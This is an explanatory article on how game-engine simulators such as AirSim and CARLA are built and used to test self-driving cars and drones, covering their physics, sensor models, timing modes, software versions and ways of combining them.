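# Game-engine simulators such as AirSim and CARLA in the safety testing of cars and drones

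## What is a game-engine simulator, and why test cars and drones in one?

A game-engine simulator is a program in which driving or flying software controls a vehicle in a computer-generated world. The world comes from a game engine, such as Unreal Engine or Unity, which video-game studios use to draw three-dimensional scenes and compute their physics in real time. The simulator adds models of the car or drone and its cameras and other sensors, and a connection through which outside software can read those sensors and send commands to the steering, brakes or motors. If the software makes a mistake, any crash is only simulated, and the engineers can restart the program.

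Two widely used open-source simulators of this kind appeared in 2017. Microsoft Research made AirSim, first for drones and a few months later for cars as well. CARLA, which simulates city driving, came from Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. Both run on Unreal Engine.

### The game loop

A game keeps running even when the player does nothing, unlike a word processor, which mostly waits for key presses. A Kansas State University textbook gives the example of Mario, whose enemies keep walking whether or not he moves. The game loop makes this possible. In the version described in Game Programming Patterns' *Game Loop*, the program reads any input that has arrived, updates the world by one small step (characters' behaviour first, then physics), renders the result as a picture, and starts again. Each pass through the loop is called a tick, or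 frame. At 60 ticks a second, each tick has about 16 milliseconds to finish, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 23 centimetres between pictures.

Within each tick, Unreal Engine computes the physics before it updates the camera, and it draws the picture last, according to *Actor Ticking in Unreal Engine*, a manual page from Unreal's maker, Epic Games. The picture therefore shows objects where that tick's physics placed them.

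A game-engine simulator replaces the player with a program. The input is a steering angle or a set of motor speeds, and the engine sends its images to the software under test instead of a screen. This suits vehicles that navigate by camera, because the engine can draw the scene from any viewpoint, fast enough to keep up with a moving vehicle, and can redraw the same street in rain or at sunset.

Physics that must run in real time only approximates real mechanics, and it can go wrong when ticks vary in length. If the engine stretches each tick to match the time that has passed, a fast computer and a slow one compute the same motion in different numbers of steps, and rounding errors leave the same object in slightly different places. In a safety test, that difference could turn a near miss into a collision. Ticks of fixed length are more stable.

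### What a test consists of

The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the software under test controls. In a simulated street with thirty cars, that software drives one and simple scripts drive the other twenty-nine.

A scenario is a description of a traffic or flight situation with parameters that testers can vary. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, distinguish scenarios that give ranges for these parameters from those that give exact values. "A pedestrian crosses while the ego vehicle approaches at between 10 and 20 metres per second" gives a range. A computer can run this scenario once testers set the speed to an exact value, such as 15 metres per second, and specify the pedestrian's starting point and pace.

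Which scenarios are relevant depends on the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A shuttle that serves one business park in daylight, at under 30 km/h, has a small domain. Its failure in a simulated snowstorm matters little if the operator doesn't run it in snow. The UN's draft global rules for automated driving, which the law firm Sidley summarised in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), require the manufacturer to describe this domain, including speed limits, lighting and other road users.

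The main reason to use a game engine is that it allows closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions affect what it senses next. When the software brakes, the simulated car slows, and the next picture shows a pedestrian ahead from a little further away than if it hadn't braked. In an open-loop test, an engineer might play a recorded drive to a braking system and note when it would have braked, but the recording continues unchanged. Zhong and colleagues point out that simulations that replay a dataset quickly become unrealistic once the car being tested leaves the path of the car that made the recording. A game engine avoids this problem because it draws every view from scratch.

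Tests also differ in how much of the real vehicle they use. In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the real control software in the simulated world. For example, PX4, an open-source autopilot program, can run on a laptop and fly a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). Hardware-in-the-loop testing also uses the real control computer, the circuit board that will later fly in the drone. Engineers wire it to the simulator, which sends it simulated sensor readings. The board works in real time and can't slow down to match a slow simulator, so Shah, Dey and colleagues (2017), in *AirSim*, designed their physics computation to run 1,000 times a second, far more often than the engine draws a picture. They also gave the simulated and real drones the same programming interface, so that developers can move an algorithm from one to the other without changing it.

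### The case for simulated testing

Some tests are too dangerous to run outside a simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, give the example of a child running onto the road ahead of the car, which a driving system must handle but nobody can responsibly stage. With drones, the concern is more often damage to the aircraft. Dimmig, Silano and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Simulators for Aerial Robots*, note that crashes cost money, disrupt development schedules and produce a steady stream of discarded parts.

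Simulators also give testers control over the conditions. Road tests are not always reproducible, according to *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021), because traffic and weather never repeat exactly. In a simulator, testers can replay a scene in which a child steps into the road, then change it so that the child steps out half a second earlier or in the rain. The first release of CARLA already offered 18 combinations of light and weather.

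Another advantage of a simulator is that it holds the exact position of every object. On a real road, testers have to measure how far the car was from a cyclist, with some error. CARLA gives the exact location and bounding box of every moving object, and also reports the force of collisions and the share of the car's footprint that strays onto a sidewalk or into an oncoming lane. It can also give the driving software a perfect depth map, or an image in which every pixel is correctly labeled (road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on). Testers can use these to find the cause of a failure. If the car still hits a pedestrian when it has perfect labels, the fault lies in its planning or control rather than its vision.

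The last argument for simulators is the number of miles they can cover. Showing by ordinary driving alone that a car is safer than a human driver would take billions of miles, and simulated miles are cheap. According to Kaur and colleagues, Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google, had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation by 2019. They also report that Waymo does not use highly detailed simulators and so does not test its perception software in them, whereas Zhong and colleagues describe Waymo's simulator as high-fidelity. If Kaur and colleagues are right, the 15 billion simulated miles tested the car's decisions but hardly tested its perception.

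### Where AirSim and CARLA came from

Vehicle simulators are older than the ones built on game engines. *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) traces two kinds back to the 1990s. Traffic-flow simulators, such as PTV Vissim and later the open-source SUMO, use simplified rules to model a whole city's traffic and show it from above. Vehicle-dynamics tools, such as CarSim and CarMaker, model a single car's mechanics in great detail and draw on extensive measurements of real vehicles. Neither kind needs much computing power, but producing realistic images did, and few new simulators appeared between 2000 and 2015.

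Neural networks for vision need huge numbers of labelled pictures to train on, and around 2016 researchers began taking them from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Dosovitskiy and colleagues complained that researchers could barely script events in the game or choose the car's sensors, and got no detailed report when the car broke a traffic rule. The game's maker also shut down the interface that researchers had relied on. Open racing simulators such as TORCS were no substitute because their racetracks had no pedestrians or intersections.

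AirSim and CARLA filled this gap, so neither began purely as a safety-testing tool. Shah and colleagues built AirSim to make testing cheaper and to generate training data. When Microsoft announced the car version in 2017, it called AirSim a system "for testing the safety of artificial intelligence", but most of the announcement is about helping researchers develop and train algorithms. The CARLA team wanted to support development, training and validation, and their experiments compared three ways of building a driver: a conventional system of separate modules, a network that imitates human drivers, and one that learns by trial and error. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination within a time limit, and the cars were allowed to ignore speed limits and traffic lights, so a car that ran every red light could pass. This simplification is reasonable for comparing learning methods but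 would be odd in a safety test, so there is good reason to check how a simulator study defined success before quoting its results.

Safety testing has since become a large part of what these simulators are used for. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that CARLA is used in research, competitions and industry, where its uses include virtual tests of production vehicles and hardware-in-the-loop set-ups. Li and colleagues found that over half of the autonomous-driving methods published in 2022 and 2023 had been trained or tested in a simulator. For decision-making methods, the share was over 70%.

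### The neighbours

Game-engine simulators have not replaced the older kinds, because each kind lacks something that another provides. Traffic simulators such as SUMO lack realistic sensor data, so according to *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (2025) they are better suited to testing planning and decision-making than perception. CARLA provides camera images but simulates vehicle mechanics less well. *R-CARLA* (2025), a project that lets users replace CARLA's vehicle model with their own, reports that the original model is not accurate enough for racing, where tyres work at the limit of their grip. An engineer who wants to know whether a car will skid in a hard swerve should probably use a vehicle-dynamics simulator.

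Drone researchers have long relied on Gazebo, a general robotics simulator that also handles arms and wheeled robots. It works well with common robot software and its flight physics is generally good enough, but its images are not photorealistic. *AgiPIX* (2026) contrasts it on this point with AirSim and with Flightmare, a drone simulator that uses the Unity engine for its graphics. Unity has no dedicated flight model, so developers must supply their own. Microsoft has stopped supporting AirSim, but *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written directions, rates it as the best overall balance of realistic images and flight physics and the most widely used simulator in that line of research.

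The newest competitors aim to be faster, because game engines produce high-quality images rather slowly by the standards of machine learning, where a program may need many millions of them. Aerial Gym, which uses Nvidia's robotics software, simulates thousands of drones at once on a graphics chip. *HyperDrone* (2026) lists it among a growing number of simulators that render many cameras in one batch.

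### The reality gap

However good the graphics, a simulated test is only as good as the simulator and its scenarios, according to Kaur and colleagues. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens to the real vehicle in the same situation. The value of simulated testing depends on what we can conclude about the real vehicle when its software passes in simulation. This now matters to regulators too, because the UN framework for automated driving adopted in June 2026 includes simulation among the credible methods of testing, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

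The original AirSim experiments show that a simulator can match reality closely in one respect and poorly in another. Shah and colleagues sent the same commands to a real quadrotor and a simulated version of it, then compared their flight paths. The paths stayed within 0.65 metres of each other on a square with 5-metre sides, and within 1.47 metres on a circle with a 10-metre radius. They attributed the differences to small modelling errors and perhaps a light wind. They also compared the accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. The real and simulated sensors were about equally noisy when the drone was still. In flight, the variance of the real readings was 9.46 m²/s⁴ against 0.00175 in simulation, more than 5,000 times as large, probably because AirSim did not model the vibration from the motors. A simulated test of whether this drone stays roughly on course might well carry over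 to the real aircraft, but a test of whether its software can cope with a noisy accelerometer almost certainly would not.

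## How do AirSim and CARLA produce a simulated flight or drive?

For drones, AirSim uses Unreal Engine to render images and detect collisions, and computes the flight with its own code. CARLA uses the engine for rendering, collisions and vehicle physics, and adds towns, traffic and sensors. A test can reveal a failure only if the simulator models the failure's physical cause.

### From motor command to movement in AirSim

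A flight controller is the small computer that keeps a drone in the air. It receives a desired state, such as a forward tilt of five degrees, estimates the actual state from its sensors, and sets the motors to reduce the difference. Shah and colleagues connected their simulator to this computer in place of the physical world, so that the simulator supplies the sensor readings and receives the motor signals.

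In each cycle, the controller sends motor signals, and AirSim's vehicle model converts them into forces and torques (turning forces). The physics engine computes how the drone moves as a result. The sensor models then calculate what each instrument would read in the new position, and AirSim sends those readings to the controller, which responds with new motor signals.

Since the simulator replaces only the sensors and the vehicle, the flight controller can be the real PX4, running in software or on its circuit board. The simulator and PX4 exchange messages in MavLink, a standard protocol for small drones. Software that makes slower decisions, such as planning a path between trees, connects through a separate programming interface, through which it reads camera images and sends the desired state that a human pilot would otherwise set by remote control.

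AirSim represents the vehicle as a rigid body, an object that cannot bend, with any number of actuators attached to it. A quadrotor has four, one for each propeller. Each actuator has a position, a direction in which it pushes, and a control value u, which for a propeller runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). The propeller's thrust F and torque τ are:

F = C ρ n² D⁴ u

τ = (1/2π) K ρ n² D⁵ u

Here ρ is the air density, n is the propeller's maximum rotation speed, D is its diameter, and C and K are coefficients that depend on its shape.

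Suppose a 1 kg quadrotor has propellers 23 cm across that spin at up to 6,400 revolutions per minute and have a thrust coefficient of 0.11. At sea level each propeller gives at most about 4.3 newtons, or 17.2 newtons for all four. The drone weighs 9.8 newtons, so it hovers when each propeller's control input, u, is about 0.57. At an altitude of 2,000 metres the air is about 18% thinner, and the same drone needs a u of about 0.70. To move sideways, the controller raises u on one side, which tilts the drone so that part of the thrust pushes it sideways.

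The air also resists the drone's movement. AirSim uses the standard drag equation, F = ½ ρ v² c A, where ρ is the air density, v is the drone's speed, c is a drag coefficient and A is the drone's cross-section facing the airflow. Doubling the speed quadruples the drag. Air also slows a spinning body, which many physics engines represent with an arbitrary damping constant. Shah and colleagues instead added up the drag over the body's surface, though they simplified the drone's shape to a rectangular box.

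The physics engine adds up all the forces, divides by the drone's mass and adds gravity to get the acceleration. A similar sum over the torques, including the leverage of each propeller around the centre of gravity, gives the change in rotation. The engine then advances the drone by one small step of length dt:

new position = position + v dt + ½ a dt²

new velocity = v + ½ (a + a′) dt

Here a is the acceleration at the start of the step and a′ is the acceleration at the end. This method, called velocity Verlet, stays stable and takes little more computation than Euler's method, the simplest alternative. Euler's method uses only the values at the start of the step, and its errors grow quickly.

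AirSim repeats this 1,000 times a second. If the quadrotor above goes from hovering to full power, it accelerates upwards at about 7.4 m/s². It rises less than a hundredth of a millimetre in the first step and 3.7 centimetres in the first hundred. At 60 pictures a second, Unreal draws a new one about every 17 steps.

Unreal detects the drone's collisions. For each one since the previous frame, it sends AirSim the point of impact, the direction the surface faces, and how deeply the two objects overlap. AirSim then computes the bounce and friction itself.

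AirSim's car mode uses the vehicle physics that comes with Unreal, as CARLA does, and none of this flight code.

### Air, gravity and sensors in AirSim

AirSim needs a model of the surroundings because the forces on the vehicle depend on them and the sensors measure them. Shah and colleagues chose models accurate enough for the purpose but fast enough to run in real time with a physical flight controller attached.

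AirSim multiplies surface gravity by about 1 − 2h/R at height h, where R is the Earth's radius. The reduction at 100 metres is only 0.003%, too small to matter to a drone, but it takes very little computation to include. The Earth's magnetic field matters more, because drones use a compass. The best-known model of the field was too slow, so AirSim treats the Earth as a simple tilted bar magnet. This reproduces the broad variation with latitude, including the trouble compasses have near the poles, but ignores local irregularities. Air pressure and temperature follow the 1976 U.S. Standard Atmosphere up to 51 kilometres. They determine the air density in the thrust equation and the reading of the barometer, which the drone uses to estimate its height.

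Each sensor model starts from the true value and makes it worse in a realistic way:

- The gyroscope and accelerometer add random noise, and also a bias that drifts over time.
- The barometer adds noise and a slow drift with a time constant of one hour, so that height estimates go gradually wrong on long flights.
- The magnetometer adds noise to the simulated magnetic field.
- The GPS receiver typically reports positions 200 milliseconds late, and its error shrinks after the start as if it were still finding satellites. At 10 metres a second, a position that is 200 milliseconds old is 2 metres behind the drone.

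The amount of noise comes largely from the manufacturers' datasheets, which describe each sensor alone and not on a vibrating airframe.

### What the flight model leaves out

The 2017 paper lists several limitations of AirSim at the time. Buildings and trees did not weaken the GPS signal. The cameras had no lens or noise models beyond those in Unreal, so their images were cleaner than those of a real camera. The physics of ground contact and crashes was crude, and AirSim had no advanced wind effects. Later releases let users set a steady wind, but gusts that curl around the corner of a building are much harder to simulate.

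AirSim also calculates each propeller's thrust only from that propeller's command and dimensions and the density of the air. Its equations leave out the way propellers disturb each other's airflow, the extra lift a drone gets just above the ground from the air it pushes down, and the strong downward draught it meets when it passes below another drone. Passing tests in AirSim is therefore decent evidence that a landing routine finds the landing pad, but much weaker evidence that it can hold the drone steady over the last half metre.

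Shah and colleagues designed AirSim's vehicle, physics and sensor models as separate parts that users can replace, so testers may be able to close this gap. With the default models, however, the simulated quadrotor flies in idealized air.

### CARLA's server and clients

CARLA consists of two programs. The server runs the simulated world and draws it. The client, usually a Python script, connects to the server over a network port and sends it instructions, so the two can run on different computers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues divided these instructions into commands and meta-commands. Commands control the car's steering, accelerator and brake. Meta-commands control the world, for example by changing the weather, attaching a sensor or resetting the simulation.

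According to the *Foundations* page of CARLA's documentation, many clients can connect to one server. One might drive the ego vehicle while another controls the traffic. A typical client loads a map, places a car on it and attaches a camera to the car. It then repeatedly waits for an image, passes it to the driving software, and sends the software's steering and braking back to the server.

The server can also record a simulation. An hour-long recording with 100 vehicles and 50 traffic lights takes about 200 megabytes. On playback, CARLA moves every vehicle and pedestrian to its recorded position at each tick. This is useful for viewing a crash from another angle, but the replay is open-loop, so it does not test the software again.

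### Roads, cars and pedestrians in CARLA

Each CARLA town has a 3D model, which the simulated cameras record and the wheels touch, and a description of the road network, which covers where the lanes run, how they connect and which signs apply to them. The team laid out the two towns in the first release by hand, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road. Since November 2018, according to CARLA's list of releases, users have been able to build their own maps by describing the roads in OpenDRIVE, a standard file format. Since version 0.9.9, the simulator has read the signals in this file and placed the stop signs, yield signs and traffic lights automatically (CARLA, 2020).

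In CARLA, the 3D street and the road description file may not match. The lane invasion detector, which reports when a car crosses a lane marking, uses the file rather than the painted lines. If someone edits the 3D street but not the file, driving software that follows the visible lines perfectly can still fail the test.

The cars in the original release of CARLA are Unreal's standard vehicles with adjusted parameters. The engine treats the body as a rigid block on sprung wheels. It calculates how hard each tyre presses on the road and how much it slips, then uses a simple formula to derive the grip. This is adequate for ordinary city driving, but it does not cover tyre temperature or wear, and the racing project R-CARLA found it inaccurate at the limit of grip.

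CARLA also simplifies weather, though less obviously. The settings that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe include the sun's position and colour, cloud, fog, rain and puddles. These change how the street looks but not how well the tyres grip it, so a wet street tests whether the software can recognise its surroundings despite rain and reflections. The car brakes as well as it would on a dry road unless the tester lowers the friction separately.

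Since December 2019, a module called the Traffic Manager has driven the other cars, controlling every vehicle in autopilot mode. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, it runs on the client side. It first updates its record of the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, then plans each car's next move and sends all the commands to the server in a single batch. To save computing time, it can also switch off the physics of cars far from the ego vehicle and slide them along their lanes.

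CARLA's simulated drivers get their information directly from the simulator, so they have no blind spots and never misjudge a distance. Testers can make them drive worse, for instance by having some ignore traffic lights, but these are mistakes the tester chose rather than ones real drivers make because they did not look. Version 0.10.0 added a connection to a traffic model from the company Inverted AI, trained on recordings of real traffic, which may make the simulated drivers' mistakes more realistic.

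Pedestrians in CARLA's original release followed a map that assigned a penalty to each location. The penalty was low on sidewalks and crossings and high on the open road, so pedestrians mostly kept to sidewalks and crossings but could cross anywhere. They also tried to avoid cars. If a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted that pedestrian and soon placed a new one elsewhere. Version 0.9.11 (December 2020) introduced "rag dolls", bodies that fall limply when hit. In either case, the simulator shows that a collision happened and how hard it was, but it doesn't reliably predict injuries.

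### How CARLA's sensors work

At first, CARLA simulated only one real type of sensor, the colour camera, though it also produced perfect depth maps and labels. CARLA's *Release 0.8.0* (2018) added a user-contributed lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Radar and an inertial sensor followed in December 2019.

The engine creates each camera image by rendering the scene from the camera's position. The client sets that position, along with the angle, field of view and depth of field. The engine approximates how light falls on surfaces to keep rendering fast. It also has to simulate the effects a real lens and image sensor would add, such as distortion, blur, noise and dirt on the glass, or the driving software will receive images that no real camera would take.

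To simulate lidar, the simulator traces a straight line from the sensor for each laser pulse and finds the first surface it hits, without using the rendered image. The result is a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. CARLA's *RayCastLidar 8cpp source* traces many lines in parallel, then discards some of the points, partly according to how weak the return is, to imitate the pulses that a real lidar loses on dark or distant objects. An infinitely thin line that stops at the first surface cannot imitate a real beam, which widens with distance and may return one echo from a fence and another from the wall behind it.

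Ticks also affect lidar. A lidar that turns ten times a second completes only half a turn in a 0.05-second tick, so a program that treats each tick's data as a full circle would have no data for one side. Nothing moves while the simulator traces the lines for a tick, whereas a real lidar keeps moving as it scans. On a car at 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 metres during a full turn, which smears the point cloud unless the software corrects for the motion. Software that makes this correction wrongly could pass in CARLA but fail on the road.

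Radar is the most simplified of the three. CARLA's *4th. Sensors and data* describes its output as a two-dimensional map of points for the elements in sight, with their movement relative to the sensor. Real radar waves reflect strongly off metal and weakly off clothing, and they bounce off guard rails and the road surface, so the sensor can report a car that is not there or detect one hidden behind the vehicle ahead. CARLA's radar does not reproduce these echoes, which cause many real problems with automatic braking.

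Some of CARLA's sensors are only for the tester. The collision detector records each contact between a vehicle and anything else, and can record several in one tick. Buildings and bushes are normally just scenery, so the server creates a temporary "fake" object for them, according to CARLA's *Sensors reference*. This lets the tester identify what kind of thing the car hit.

### Simulated time and real time

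CARLA advances simulated time in steps called ticks. A tick might represent 50 milliseconds of simulated time but take the computer 10 or 200 milliseconds to compute. By default, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, each tick represents however long the server needs to compute it, so simulated time keeps pace with real time but the ticks vary in length. Testers can set a fixed length instead. With ticks of 0.05 seconds, the server computes 20 for each simulated second.

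If the simulator advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, moves about 0.7 metres per step. The driving software receives no new data between steps, so it cannot react to anything in between. A step of 0.1 seconds would double the distance to 1.4 metres.

Steps of 0.05 seconds are too coarse for springs and tyres, so CARLA divides each tick into smaller steps for the physics alone. By default, each physics step lasts at most 0.01 seconds and a tick can have up to ten, which limits the tick to 0.1 seconds. The car in the example moves through five physics steps of 14 centimetres between one picture and the next. The CARLA team plotted a car's speed and vertical acceleration for different physics step lengths. The results agreed for steps of 0.01 seconds or less, but the car's speed became increasingly unsteady as the steps grew longer than that.

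A separate setting controls whether the server waits for the client. In asynchronous mode, the default, the server computes ticks without waiting. In synchronous mode, it computes the next tick only when the client sends a message telling it to. Only one client should send this message, because the server responds to each message from any client. If two clients sent it, the world would advance twice as often as intended.

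The CARLA team recommends synchronous mode with a fixed tick for running driving software, partly because camera images come from the graphics chip and usually arrive a couple of ticks late. At 50 km/h, an image that is two ticks old shows the street from 1.4 metres further back. Unless the simulation waits, the software's camera and lidar data are not guaranteed to show the same moment. Synchronous mode should not be combined with a variable tick, because the server counts its waiting time as simulated time, so a slow client produces very long ticks and the physics breaks down.

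A fixed tick and a waiting server are also necessary, though not sufficient, for a test to run the same way twice.

### The missing thinking time

Synchronous mode has a cost that is easy to overlook. While the driving software analyses an image, the simulated world stands still.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. In synchronous mode, the simulated car does not move while the software analyses the picture, however long that takes, so it stops with 1.2 metres to spare and passes the test. If the analysis takes 0.3 seconds, the same car on a real road would travel 4.2 metres before the brakes came on, and would hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h.

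In synchronous mode, a program that takes ten seconds to process each picture would do just as well as one that makes the same decisions in ten milliseconds. Passing a test in this mode is therefore evidence that the software decides correctly, but not that it decides in time.

In asynchronous mode, the simulated world keeps moving while the software computes, but this does not measure the delay properly either. With a fixed tick, the server runs as fast as it can. If it computes 40 ticks of 0.05 seconds in a real second, simulated time runs at double speed, and 0.3 seconds of computing becomes a delay of 0.6 seconds, in which the car travels 8.3 metres. A slower machine that computes only 10 ticks a second would halve the delay to 0.15 seconds, or 2.1 metres. With a variable tick, the simulated delay is about right for the tester's computer, which may be much faster or slower than the one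 in the car.

A better solution is to measure the software's delay on the car's own computer and add it back in the simulation. If the software needs 0.3 seconds, the tester can keep synchronous mode and hold back every command for six ticks. This works as long as the delay is fairly constant. If the delay jumps when the street is crowded, which is when it matters most, the tester has to model that too.

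AirSim's flight physics normally runs in real time, so a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 3 metres without new instructions while its navigation program computes for 0.3 seconds. This is realistic if the program runs on the computer that the drone will carry. AirSim's programming interface can also pause the simulation between decisions, which removes the effect of computing time, as in CARLA. The PX4 autopilot can run in lockstep mode, in which it and the simulator wait for each other at every step. Lockstep is convenient on a slow laptop, but it hides any delay in the autopilot.

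### Versions and maintainers

The names AirSim and CARLA each now cover several programs. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would archive the original AirSim, which means that the code remains public but Microsoft no longer maintains it. Microsoft started a commercial successor, Project AirSim, and later gave it up. Some of the former Microsoft engineers then formed a team to continue Project AirSim as open-source software. According to IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim*, the new version runs on Unreal Engine 5.2 and has lidar, radar and battery models. It supports PX4 as a program, as a physical board or in lockstep. It can also run without graphics, which suits tests of pure flight control. Environments and programs written for the old AirSim need to be converted, and the project publishes a guide for this.

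Two other projects started as copies of the original code. Colosseum came from Codex Laboratories. Cosys-AirSim, from a research group at the University of Antwerp, added sensors for industrial use, such as radar and ultrasonic sensors. When a study reports using AirSim, it's worth checking which of these it used, because the physics and sensors may differ.

CARLA's developers still work on the project, with support from a consortium of companies that includes Nvidia. Moving from Unreal Engine 4 to Unreal Engine 5 has been difficult. Version 0.10.0 made the move in December 2024, with more detailed geometry and more natural light. According to CARLA's *Releases*, it also replaced the old physics engine, PhysX, with Chaos. Suspension now behaves more realistically, and the rebuilt map has potholes and speed bumps that affect the wheels.

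CARLA's move to Unreal Engine 5.5 left out many useful features. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) reports that the weather was fixed at daylight, with no rain or fog. Only one of the old towns was available, and users could not import their own OpenDRIVE roads. The links to outside simulators of traffic and vehicle dynamics were disabled or untested. The simulation peaked at about 25 frames a second in the team's own tests. Without rain, the better graphics do not obviously make this version an improvement for safety testers.

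So the team kept the older line going, and version 0.9.16, from September 2025, still uses Unreal Engine 4.26. It added left-hand traffic for countries such as Britain and Japan, pedestrians in wheelchairs, and a way to draw scenes learned from real sensor recordings (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). It was still the latest Unreal 4 release in a mid-2026 copy of CARLA's *Downloads*.

CARLA 1.0, the new main version, appeared in late 2026. According to CARLA's current documentation, it is available for Linux and Windows and uses Unreal Engine 5.8. It covers rural roads and highways as well as cities, and it restores weather. The documentation also includes 79 procedures that an AI coding assistant can follow to install CARLA, import maps, and write and run scenarios. TIER IV (2026), the Japanese company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced in November that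 it had helped build Autoware support into the new version.

Results from different versions may not be comparable. The same braking test may end differently under PhysX and Chaos because the two engines model the wheels and suspension differently. Small releases can also affect results. CARLA temporarily lost its synchronous mode until version 0.9.4 restored it in March 2019, so a study that used one of the few versions without it could not make the simulated world wait for the software. More changes are likely, since Epic plans Unreal Engine 5.8 as the last major release before Unreal Engine 6.

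## Which assets, learning toolkits and engines can be connected?

AirSim supplies a drone and CARLA supplies a town full of traffic, but a test often needs things that neither project made, such as a forest, a particular truck or a complete driving program. Users can connect these to either simulator, and their choices affect which failures a test can find.

### Dropping AirSim into a finished world

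A plug-in is a package of code that adds functions to a program without rewriting it. Microsoft's *Welcome to AirSim* describes AirSim as a plug-in that users can add to any Unreal environment. Testers can therefore fly simulated drones in a landscape made for a game instead of building their own.

In OpenHUTB's *创建和设置虚幻环境* ("Creating and setting up an Unreal environment"), the user copies AirSim's plug-in folder into the main folder of the Unreal project, then adds an entry to the project's settings file. Cosys-Lab's *Creating and Setting Up Unreal Environment*, the guide to the Antwerp version of AirSim, uses Landscape Mountains, a free environment from Epic's marketplace, as its example.

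Project AirSim still works this way. Its package contains the simulator, libraries that define the robot and advance the simulation, and a separate plug-in with the drone's 3D model. IAMAI Simulations' *Using Project AirSim Plugin in Custom Environments* tells users to copy the folder, set the game mode, and, if the project has no code of its own, add an empty C++ class so that Unreal can build the plug-in. The game mode starts the world and determines what appears in it. Users should set it for both the project and the map, since a map's setting overrides the project's.

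The plug-in has no information about the scenery. In Sun Temple, a free Epic sample scene, the default starting point is on top of a statue, so the guide's instructions place the drone four metres to the left. A drone that appears in the editor may also be missing once the user turns the project into a stand-alone program, because Unreal leaves out files that the project doesn't refer to, and these may include the drone's 3D model.

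Microsoft also released an experimental version of AirSim for Unity. To add it to a Unity project, a user copies in two folders and moves a few objects, including the camera, the on-screen display and the car, from a demonstration scene, according to Microsoft's *Adding AirSim to Custom Unity Projects*. A second demonstration scene provides the objects for the drone. Since AirSim's car mode relies on the engine's own vehicle physics, a car would presumably handle differently in Unity than in Unreal. The Unity version was still experimental when Microsoft stopped updating AirSim, so it is a poor basis for new safety work.

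CARLA is harder to add to an existing environment. The Unreal 4 version needs CARLA's own modified copy of the engine, and its traffic needs a road description file, which a marketplace landscape doesn't have. Users usually import scenery into CARLA instead.

### Two simulators in one world

CARLA has no drones and AirSim has no realistic traffic. *CARLA-AIR* (Zeng, Wen and Zhang, 2026) combines the two simulators in a single Unreal program, so a drone can fly over CARLA's streets while cars and pedestrians move below.

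The main obstacle to running CARLA and AirSim together was that Unreal Engine 4 allows only one game mode per world. CARLA's game mode starts the weather, the traffic and the server that client programs connect to. AirSim's game mode reads the user's settings and creates the drone. If the user picks one, Unreal skips the other's start-up without warning, and much of the skipped simulator's programming interface does not work.

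Zeng and colleagues got around this by writing a new game mode that inherits everything from CARLA's and creates AirSim's flight actor once CARLA has finished starting. This works because AirSim's flight code belongs to an actor, Unreal's term for any object that a program can place in a world. CARLA's functions depend so closely on its game mode that moving them elsewhere would mean rewriting much of CARLA. The team changed about 35 lines of CARLA's source and added about 1,400 lines of new code. Each simulator keeps its own server, so existing scripts for either one still run, and all 89 automated tests of CARLA's programming interface passed.

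The two simulators also describe positions differently. Unreal works in centimetres, with x pointing forward, y to the right and z up, which mathematicians call a left-handed system. AirSim follows the aviation custom of north, east and down, in metres, which is right-handed. If p is a point in Unreal's coordinates and o is the shared origin, the position in AirSim's coordinates is:

north = (pₓ − oₓ) / 100

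east = (p_y − o_y) / 100

down = −(p_z − o_z) / 100

Suppose the origin is at (1000, 2000, 50) and the top of a lamp post is at (3500, 1200, 1250). The differences are 2500, −800 and 1200 centimetres, so AirSim's coordinates for the top of the lamp post are (25, −8, −12), which means 25 metres north of the origin, 8 metres west and 12 metres up. A script that leaves out the minus sign on the vertical coordinate sends the drone to a point 12 metres below the origin. Positions read through CARLA's Python interface are already in metres, so dividing them by 100 would make every distance a hundred times too small.

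The older way to combine simulators is a bridge, a program that passes messages between two simulators that run separately, each with its own clock and graphics. Zeng and colleagues cite a delay of 1 to 5 milliseconds per picture for one such bridge, compared with less than 0.5 milliseconds for their own design. The loss of synchrony matters more. If the drone's simulator lags by one tick of 50 milliseconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h appears to the drone 0.7 metres behind its true position. In one demonstration of CARLA-Air, a drone descended from 12 metres onto the roof of a moving car in about 20 seconds and ended within half a metre of its target, a margin that a one-tick lag could use up.

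A bridge can make two simulators running in separate processes wait for each other at every tick, though this takes time and is easy to set up wrongly. Zeng and colleagues' claim that separate processes cannot guarantee matching sensor data therefore seems too strong.

Running everything in one program doesn't completely solve the timing problem either. In CARLA-Air the flight physics runs separately at about 1,000 steps a second, while the cars move once per tick. If the flight physics keeps to real time, as AirSim's normally does, and a tick representing 50 milliseconds takes 100 to compute, the drone flies for 100 milliseconds while the cars drive for 50. Zeng and colleagues list better synchronisation of the two physics engines as future work. When they recorded 12 sensor streams over 1,000 ticks, the streams drifted apart by up to one tick while the disk was under heavy load.

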